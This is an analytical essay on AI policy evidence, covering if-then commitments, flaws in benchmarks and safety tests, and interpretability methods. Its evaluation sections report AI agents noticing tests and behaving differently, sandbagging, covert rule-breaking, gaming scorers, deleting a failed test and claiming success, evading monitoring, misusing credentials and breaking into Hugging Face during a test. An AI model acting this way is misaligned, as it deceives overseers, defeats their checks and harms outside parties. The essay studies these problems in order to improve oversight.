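Their second reason is historical. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries spent decades calling for more research, and Casper and colleagues see the same tactic in disputes over acid rain and the ozone layer. They invite readers to guess the sources of three anonymous statements that are hard to tell apart. The statements come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress against an AI bill in California.

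The comparison is effective, but it shows only that industries can abuse demands for evidence. We can't use it to tell whether a particular demand is an abuse. The danger was real in all these cases, but we know that only in hindsight, and people who rightly doubted an imaginary danger would have asked for evidence in much the same words.

Those who fear premature rules also have a serious case, and Casper and colleagues quote several of them fairly. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed that bill, SB 1047, he said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wants governments to first understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial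 general intelligence, because there are no past cases to calibrate against.

This last objection is the most serious, because it means that nobody can assign a value to p. But it doesn't favour waiting, since showing that waiting is better would also require a value for p.

Casper and colleagues respond mainly by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for instance by making them register a model or report an incident. Food law does both when it bans ingredients and requires nutrition labels. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules, which help to reduce it.

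They list 15 measures of this sort, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and records of computing power. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute. The count is now dated. A January 2026 guide listed among METR's notes covers newer American state legislation, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

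Casper and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that the measures would burden developers. They answer that documentation is much less burdensome than a ban, and that leading companies have already promised some of the more demanding measures, such as risk assessments. This answer works for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but less well for a small company without a compliance department. The second objection is that documentation requirements might lead to bans. Their answer to this is stronger, because legislators who go further after seeing the information would be acting on evidence, which is what the critics asked for.

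However, they are too quick to treat process rules as nearly free of risk. A law can entrench a bad procedure just as it can a bad prohibition. If it requires a safety test that turns out not to predict how models behave in use, companies will keep passing it and the public may feel safer than it is.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Among academic work, Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, which argued that policies involving a strong commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. They found its recommendations too vague and objected that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to industry. All 17 also signed the *Science* article the following year. It makes more concrete proposals than the 2024 article, warns of the tobacco precedent and includes a statement of interests.

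The remaining dispute is over how much evidence a government needs before it adopts a substantive rule, such as one that stops a company from releasing a model. Neither article gives a general answer.

### If-then commitments

One proposed response to the dilemma is to agree on precautions before the evidence exists. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model can substantially help a novice build a biological weapon.

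People don't have to agree on a forecast to make these commitments. Someone who expects such a model next year can sign the same commitment as someone who expects it never to arrive, and the sceptic expects the commitment to require almost nothing. Bommasani and colleagues note that governments already use plans of this type in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier AI Safety Framework, a developer's published plan for managing risks as its models improve. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary.

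In the invented example, suppose that a test costs 1 and always detects the danger before any damage. The expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, far less than any other option. But if the test misses half of the dangerous cases, and half of the damage then occurs before other evidence arrives, the expected cost rises to 4. If it misses all of them, the expected cost is 6.5, which is worse than not testing.

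Several AI companies ran into this problem in 2025, when they tested new models and could neither confirm nor rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards, which was probably sensible, but it means that uncertainty triggered the response.

An if-then commitment does not resolve the evidence dilemma when nobody can measure its trigger, because it still has to assign the burden of proof. If precautions apply whenever a developer cannot show that a model is safe, the commitment amounts to acting early. The precautions will apply almost all the time, since no existing method can show with high confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If precautions apply only after somebody has demonstrated the danger, the commitment amounts to waiting, and the demonstration may come too late.

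Better triggers are possible but expensive. The survey suggests that AI outperforming researchers on month-long projects would be a useful trigger, because it would change sceptics' minds. But setting the human standard requires paying skilled researchers for months of work. A cheaper test that everyone already expects AI to pass would provide very little new evidence.

Rapid progress could also let a model go from harmless to dangerous between tests. If six years of progress happen in two, a company that tests its models every six months will see as much change between tests as it used to see in 18 months. More frequent tests would help, if the testers can keep up.

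Finally, some risks have no obvious trigger. The International AI Safety Report also covers job losses and growing reliance on AI companions. Both risks depend on how many people use a system and for how long. A commitment could use unemployment or loneliness as its trigger instead of a capability, but by the time either rose, the harm would already have begun.

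## Why test results do not predict behaviour in use

An if-then commitment needs a test that shows when a model has become dangerous. Developers also rely on tests to decide whether to release a model, and customers use them to choose between products. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

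The International AI Safety Report's section on current capabilities mostly describes systems that do well in controlled tests and worse in real work, so that test scores exaggerate their usefulness. But testers can also miss abilities that a model has, and in November 2026 researchers at OpenAI reported that six models had behaved worse in a safety test than in comparable real use. Because the error can go either way, readers cannot correct for it by lowering every score by a fixed amount.

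### Contaminated and faulty tests

Most developers don't track whether test questions have leaked into their training data (contamination), so readers usually can't tell how much of a score comes from memorisation.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model solves one by writing code that passes a set of automatic checks. The International AI Safety Report includes the benchmark in its chart of progress between April 2023 and November 2025. On 23 February 2026, 20 days after the report came out, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

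Contamination raises scores and faulty checks lower them, but the two errors don't cancel out. The faulty checks affect at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, so a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%. A model that remembered the expected answers could score higher, so a higher score near the top of the scale may only reflect better recall of those answers.

Writing new questions helps only until they leak into training data too. Testers can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes, which are common. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark.

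### Small changes in wording

A model's score also depends on how testers phrase the task. For example, adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem can significantly lower accuracy. Wording can have a very large effect in tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, a set of 5,874 tasks that the AI company Scale built with the University of Maryland and others. In each task, an agent can choose between a safe method that keeps failing and a harmful shortcut that works. The testers told the models the shortcut's consequences. They compared how often models took the shortcut when its tool had a name that suggested harm, such as "use_fake_data", and when the name sounded harmless, such as "use_synthetic_data".

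| Model | Misuse with a telling name | Misuse with a harmless name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o3, under maximum pressure | 10.5% | 40.3% |

Only the name of the tool changed. Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that Claude 4 Sonnet takes the harmful shortcut about one time in eight, and someone who saw only the last would conclude almost half the time. The last column may be closer to real use, because programmers rarely give their tools names that suggest wrongdoing. But neither column estimates how often this happens in ordinary work, where the safe method usually works at least some of the time.

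### Tidy tasks and time horizons

Many benchmarks cover a narrow part of what people use AI for. Most are heavily skewed towards English, for instance. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, so a school in Addis Ababa could learn very little from a good average score.

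METR tries to put test scores on a more meaningful scale by expressing them as time horizons, which are the basis for the 2026 edition's forecasts of software ability. It times skilled people on a range of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability. For the best agents in the 2026 edition, this was a little over two hours at a success rate of 50%, but only 25 minutes at 80%. An employer who needs reliable work would learn more from the 80% horizon, or from a 99% horizon, which would presumably be far shorter.

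METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people or agents. In another study in the 2026 edition, an agent wrote code that worked, but people had to improve its documentation, formatting and quality substantially before a real project could use it. Even a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail an agent's whole task.

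The best agents have since exceeded the range that this measure covers reliably. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. The estimates also depend on statistical choices. A correction in March had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In June, METR published three incompatible time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that the figures were not robust. A regulator who wanted to use a time horizon to trigger stricter rules would have to choose one of the three.

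### Scores that rise with computing power

It is harder to give a reasoning model a single test score, because it does better when it has more computing power to work through a problem. Bengio and colleagues show this with a small model called s1, whose results on a mathematics competition and on doctoral-level science questions improved substantially when researchers let it compute for longer, with no further training.

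A single test measures what a model can do on a particular budget. A developer that tests a model on a small budget before release may underestimate what a government or a well-funded criminal group could get it to do. Reporting scores at several budgets would help, because readers could see whether scores were still rising at the highest budget, which would mean the test had not found the model's limit.

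### Experienced programmers with AI

A model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well people perform with its help. Bengio and colleagues make this point about programmers using a randomised trial by METR, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The 16 participants completed 246 tasks on mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, most participants used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

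The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they believed the cut had been 20%. AI had actually increased their working time by 19%.

By METR's other measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR thus found that a model did impressive work alone but slowed experts down when they used it. One likely reason is that someone with five years' experience of a project already knows most of what an AI system has to work out. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and high quality standards.

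The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general, because it was small and its participants were unusually familiar with their code. Other studies in the 2026 edition found that developers completed certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI. The tools have also improved a great deal.

METR's later results suggest a speed-up. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial who took part again were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, although both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As the tools become more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without them for comparison.

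The developers' mistaken belief may be the trial's most durable result. Companies that don't trust benchmarks often ask their staff whether AI helps. The developers in this trial were experts who had just finished the work, and they still got the direction of the effect wrong.

### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

The 2026 edition also relies on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a study of deepfake detectors, which try to distinguish AI-generated images, video and audio from real ones. The study tested detectors on fakes that people had shared on social media in 2024. It scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

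Ready-made open-source detectors performed much worse on new material than on older academic datasets, with AUC falling by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a 50% fall from a score near 1 removes almost all of a detector's ability to distinguish real from fake. The highest score on the new material was 0.58.

The researchers suspected that detectors had learned patterns in the academic datasets that don't exist in current fakes. For example, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), differences in compression and resolution had distorted results on GenImage, a collection of millions of real and generated images. If the fakes in a dataset are compressed differently from the photographs, a detector can score well by checking compression, but it then fails on a social media site that compresses everything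 the same way.

Some of the gap was easy to close. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) more carefully tuned the settings of an open-source method that had done poorly even after further training on the new material. Its accuracy rose by 18 points to 81%, almost level with the leading commercial detector's 82%. So the original comparison partly measured how well the researchers had set up the detectors. Still, no commercial detector in the study reached 90%.

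A detector's accuracy score can mislead even if the detector is just as accurate in use as in testing, because tests usually contain a much larger share of fakes than ordinary life does. Suppose a detector is right 82% of the time about both real and fake videos, and one video in 100 is fake. Out of 10,000 videos, it would correctly flag 82 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 1,782 real ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right.

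### What a hundred failures prove

A model's failure on a test of a dangerous ability is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Basic probability theory shows that this holds even for an ideal test.

Say a model attempts a dangerous task 100 times and never succeeds. If its real success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)^100. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

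(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. As a rule of thumb, n failures and no successes leave room for a success rate of about 3/n.

Even a 3% success rate matters, because people can try again. Someone using a model at that limit would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts, and a 95% chance in 100. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Running that many tests is affordable for a multiple-choice question but very expensive for a task that takes an agent two days.

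The calculation usually fails because it also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. If all 100 attempts fail because of the same bad prompt or missing tool, the testers have learned about as much as they would have from one. The 3% limit also doesn't apply to a user with better prompts, better software or more computing power, because the test attempts don't represent what that user would do.

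### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may also change its behaviour because of the test.

Tests contain many clues that a model can use to recognise them, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that this awareness can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at noticing invented data, inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that look planted. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next, so testers can't build a realistic scenario once and keep using it.

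The best-known figures come from a joint study in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes 26 tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and a training method meant to reduce such actions. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the rate at which the models wrote that they might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

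The researchers thought that greater awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement. If awareness matters only when a model writes it down, the extra 2.2 points of awareness in o3 could explain at most about a sixth of its 12.6-point fall in covert actions. For o4-mini, the extra 4.6 points could explain about half of the 8.4-point fall. The share could be higher if models also notice tests without writing that they have.

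In a separate experimental training run at OpenAI, awareness rose much further, from 2% to 20.6%. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and had nothing to do with scheming. This suggests that making models more capable can also make them more aware, so developers can't avoid the problem just by being careful with safety training.

These percentages cover only what models write in their reasoning, which is an incomplete record of how they reach a decision. Anthropic has tried to examine its models' internal states instead. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong article, reports that an investigator with tools for reading these states reviewed transcripts of safety audits. Awareness of being in a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three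 earlier models.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that notices a test might behave better to make a good impression, or it might break a rule because it thinks nothing is at stake. A rate of 43% would be harmless if the choices came out the same either way. What matters for safety is the difference in behaviour, and measuring that requires a comparison.

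### Worse in the test than in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI behaved in testing and in use. They looked at a safety test of whether agents respect warnings they come across during a long task, then searched anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for comparable situations with real users.

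Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen found all six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Most people worry about the opposite, that models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, so they sometimes mistake real work for a test.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain the gap. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. A model that suspects a trick may dismiss a genuine warning as part of it.

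The correlation could have other causes, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the agents only that they were in a test had no significant effect. Telling them the correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because that comparison matched test situations to Codex records only approximately. Six models from one company are also too few to generalise from.

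An outside researcher got a different result for an Anthropic model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put agents in an environment where they could take a forbidden shortcut to a good score. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with rates of 57% and 53%.

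The two results are compatible, because peralice's line mentioned behaviour, which hints at the test's purpose, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose is what matters. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative, and the figures come from a single, deliberately obvious trap. At most, they show that one recent model can behave much better when it knows that someone is checking, a pattern people had feared.

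### Points without the work

Models also exploit scoring rules. They may get a high score without doing what the test is meant to measure, for instance by writing a program that works only on the examples the scorer checks. peralice found that Fable 5.2 appeared almost perfectly honest on most of a larger set of tests, but closer inspection showed that it had sometimes claimed its solutions used different numbers from those in its code.

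Exploits distort a test of ability because the model gets points for something it didn't do. Testers can inspect the runs and remove those points, but they first have to notice the exploit and then decide whether to count the run as a failure or exclude it. Counting it as a failure could understate the model's ability, since a model that finds a clever loophole might well have been able to do the task without it.

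An exploit can also have consequences outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. Testers usually treat an exploit as a measurement fault, but in this case the test also caused an attack on a real company.

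### Loss of control

The February 2026 edition says that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It is hard to prove that a system lacks an ability.

Evaluation awareness makes this problem even harder. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that it has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. They worry that more aware models could fake good behaviour during training or get around oversight inside the company that built them. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also describes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly. A model might do this to hide a dangerous ability, so that it is more likely to be released or is monitored less.

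Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously when nobody is watching. The test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and a safe model always passes. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 10%.

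Failures also become harder to interpret. Hsu and Arnesen's models often failed because they misunderstood what the test was for, so these failures are weak evidence of what they would do with real power. When models exploit scoring rules, their scores become less reliable, but the exploits are also direct evidence of a tendency to pursue goals by means that the people in charge didn't intend, which matters for loss of control.

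In February, the best support for the statement in the 2026 edition came from everyday use, so it didn't depend on models' honesty in tests. Agents lost track of long tasks while working for users who wanted them to succeed, and a system that can't get past a pop-up advertisement is unlikely to evade human control for long. This argument was reasonable for the systems of 2025, but it is much weaker now that agents can complete far longer tasks and the Hugging Face attack has shown that a group of them could escape an environment meant to contain them.

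The attack was not a loss of control in the sense that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI contained the agents after discovering what had happened, so it doesn't prove the February statement wrong. But the statement covers evidence published before December 2025, so it can't be relied on to describe the systems in use a year later. Whether it is still true is an open question, and models increasingly recognise the tests that would answer it.

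### Proposals for a science of evaluation

Bengio and colleagues mention an emerging "evaluation science", whose supporters want tests with external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test. One approach is to use more realistic tasks, and recent benchmarks measure performance on economically valuable work and real remote jobs. These are less narrow than older benchmarks, but their questions can still leak into training data, and testing an agent alone on a paid job isn't the same as testing a person who does that job with an agent's help.

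Anthropic is trying to make its safety tests more realistic by starting from transcripts of real internal work and connecting the model to realistic infrastructure. It doesn't think this is enough, partly because its measures of the model's awareness of being tested are imperfect and may miss cases.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes an OpenAI method called deployment simulation. Researchers take anonymised conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next response. They then measure how often the new model misbehaves. Because the conversations are a representative sample of real use, this rate should predict the rate after release.

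The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a trial with about 1.3 million conversations and four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers looked at 20 types of misbehaviour. When the rate of one changed significantly from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for standard tests and 50% for random guessing. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any data from real use, so they could not have adjusted the method to fit the results. They analysed the other three models after the fact, so those results are less convincing.

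The standard tests did so badly here partly because their designers write difficult questions to provoke rare failures, and such questions are a poor guide to average behaviour. The tests are also easy to spot. When researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it recognised standard safety tests at least 98.9% of the time. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that realistic context seems to reduce this awareness significantly.

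The method can miss rare events, as OpenAI acknowledges. By the rule of thumb above, finding no cases of some behaviour in 1.3 million conversations is compatible with a rate of about 2.3 per million. If 700 million people each had one conversation a week, that rate would produce about 1,600 cases a week, and a single case could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The simulation also draws on how people used the previous model, so it can't include requests that nobody makes until a more capable model exists. Agents are harder to simulate because researchers also have to simulate the replies from the agents' tools, and a model may notice the inconsistencies.

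Measuring behaviour after release avoids the need for simulation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for misbehaviour. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents overstating their success, each in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then said that it had converted the tests. No test before release can provide figures from actual use, but these figures become available only after people have started using the model. The sessions came from one public dataset and from Transluce's own staff and tools, so other users may see different rates.

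OpenAI also gives auditing agents a lot of computing power and has them search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. Such audits are a good way to discover problems, but they can't establish how common those problems are, because the auditor looks for the worst cases. If an audit finds nothing, the auditor may just not have been good enough to find the problem.

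Hsu and Arnesen's approach may be the most useful addition, because OpenAI has started to track the difference between tests and real use directly. With enough such comparisons, testers could learn which tests predict behaviour and drop the others. But only companies with many users have the records to do this, and outsiders would have to trust their figures. The approach also works only for behaviour that occurs in ordinary use. Testers have no real cases to compare with a test of whether a model would help to build a biological weapon or resist an attempt to shut it down.

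## What cannot yet be seen inside models

Some models recognise safety tests, so testers would like evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves. In principle, they could examine its computation. A developer can record every number inside a model as it runs, but nobody can reliably turn those numbers into an explanation of the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues write in section 3.1 that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. It is hard to find the part of a model responsible for a given behaviour because a model has billions or trillions of parameters and spreads each piece of information across many neurons (simple processing units).

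Interpretability methods try to explain the inner workings of AI models. The International AI Safety Report says these methods need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists can't yet give robust figures for how reliably an AI system will avoid a specific harm. This makes it harder to write testing standards or decide who is liable for an accident. According to Section 3.3, developers have made little use of interpretability in production systems so far, and experts disagree about its promise.

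### What a regulator would need to know

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard for understanding how a network makes decisions. People must be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it looked inside its model and found no sign of deception. The regulator would need to know how often the method detects deception when it is present, and how often it raises false alarms, on inputs unlike those used to develop it. The regulator would also want evidence that the model uses the information the method reads, and that a simpler test would not have done as well.

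The detection rate is hard to measure because it requires models that are known to be dangerous. Researchers therefore build "model organisms", models that they deliberately train to have a flaw. If a method finds the flaw in all n of the models it is tried on, the lowest detection rate p compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves

pⁿ = 0.05

Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a detection rate as low as 22%. Establishing a rate of at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row. Flaws that researchers plant may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

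### Probes

A probe is the simplest of the main methods. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations. Researchers collect the activations for examples they have labelled, such as harmful and harmless requests. They then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. With activations h, weights w and a constant b, the probe gives a new request the score

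w · h + b

A high score means that the activations resemble those for the harmful examples. Calculating it costs almost nothing and leaves the model unchanged.

A probe can learn a difference between the groups other than the intended one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, noticed that their harmless examples included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe could have scored well on this data just by detecting question marks.

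They removed such differences and trained a probe on 4,046 examples, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 model. They tested it on 3,850 examples from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. The probe had an AUC of 0.999, on the same scale as the deepfake detectors, where 1 is perfect. The result surprised the researchers, who expect that probes could already monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little computation.

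This is good evidence for probes when people can label the examples. A person can read a request and decide whether it is harmful, but labelling examples of deception requires knowing when a model is deceiving someone.

Even an accurate probe finds only a correlation, so it may detect information that the model contains but does not use. For example, a probe for illegal requests could work perfectly on a model even if legality has no effect on how the model responds.

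### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what researchers thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find a model's concepts without labels. Studying neurons one at a time doesn't work well for this, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead look for "features", which are patterns across many neurons, and hope that each one corresponds to a single concept.

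The input is a large collection of activations, usually from one layer. The autoencoder is a small network that converts each list of activations h into a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from f. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that stands in for the number of active features because that number is difficult to minimise directly. For any new text, the trained autoencoder gives a short list of active features. These have no labels, so a person or another AI model has to work out what each one means, typically from the texts that activate it most strongly.

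The sparsity penalty distorts the measured strength of features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues designed a new version of the sparse autoencoder to address the penalty's side effects, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In a simplified case with one feature of true strength x, minimising (x − f)² + λf gives a measured strength of f = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 is measured as 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 is measured as zero.

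Researchers can also mislabel features. A feature that seems to mean "danger" in the 20 examples that activate it most strongly may respond to something else in examples that activate it weakly.

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers can't check directly what share of them an autoencoder has found. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of the features. The share could differ for a real model, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped to certify a model by listing all its concepts and checking that none was dangerous.

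The practical results are also disappointing. Probes built on a few autoencoder features coped worse with unfamiliar requests than an ordinary probe did. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because such probes have less room to learn accidental patterns. The best single feature fell short of the ordinary probe. Combining five or more features nearly closed the gap, but the probes were still weaker on unfamiliar data.

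The autoencoder caused part of the problem by discarding useful information. When the researchers trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its performance fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A regulator who saw only the first figure would think the reconstruction was almost perfect.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match autoencoders at several tasks, including spotting faults in datasets. They wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they had wanted autoencoders to outperform simpler methods, but that early successes kept disappearing once they found a strong method to compare autoencoders with.

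The Google DeepMind team lowered the priority of autoencoder research after its own results and similar results elsewhere. It did not abandon the method, which had helped it discover the question-mark problem.

In a discussion under the team's post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments don't test how well autoencoders identify concepts, because even a perfect list of concepts might not produce a better detector of harmful requests. He thought some of the failures should instead lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, because they show that simple classifiers can do more than expected.

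Marks is probably right about what the experiments test, but his argument doesn't help a regulator much. An incomplete list of concepts is useful to a researcher looking for ideas, but a regulator who wants to confirm that something is absent needs to know what the list leaves out.

### Circuit tracing

An autoencoder shows which features are active, but not how one leads to another. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to reconstruct the steps between a prompt and an answer.

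An attribution graph is a diagram of features joined by arrows. To make one, researchers start with a set of features for the model's layers, run a single prompt, and record which features are active. They keep the model's attention fixed (which earlier words it draws on at each point) so that the remaining connections are easier to calculate. They then estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weak connections.

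For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a graph might have arrows from "webs" to "spider" and from "spider" to "8", even though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Any mistakes in the features carry over to the graph. If the autoencoder missed a concept, the graph will omit it too and may attribute its effect to something else. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it can show what information the model took from an earlier word, but not why the model attended to that word. Removing weak connections makes the graph readable but can hide many small influences that matter in combination.

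Each graph also covers only one prompt. A graph may show that a model refused one request because it recognised a weapon, but the model may refuse the next request for another reason, or comply with it. A regulator would need evidence that the same mechanism works across many prompts, including ones nobody has tried.

Researchers can check a graph by changing a feature and seeing whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts. These experiments are more convincing than a graph that only looks plausible.

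### Words a model has not written

The best recent evidence that interpretability can work relies on such experiments. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for internal patterns that make one of Anthropic's Claude models more likely to say a particular word, now or later.

For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the model's final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers J for that layer. Multiplying the activations h by J, and then by the table W that the model itself uses to turn its final state into words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary:

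W · J · h

This leaves out a rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are a rough list of what the model is disposed to say. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of slopes.

On the prompt about webs, the lens shows "spider" partway through the model's processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

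In a more systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The first part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. When they asked the model to think of something and replaced that part with the same part of a different concept, the new concept reached the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest instead. The swaps show more than a probe alone could, because they give evidence that the model uses what the lens reads.

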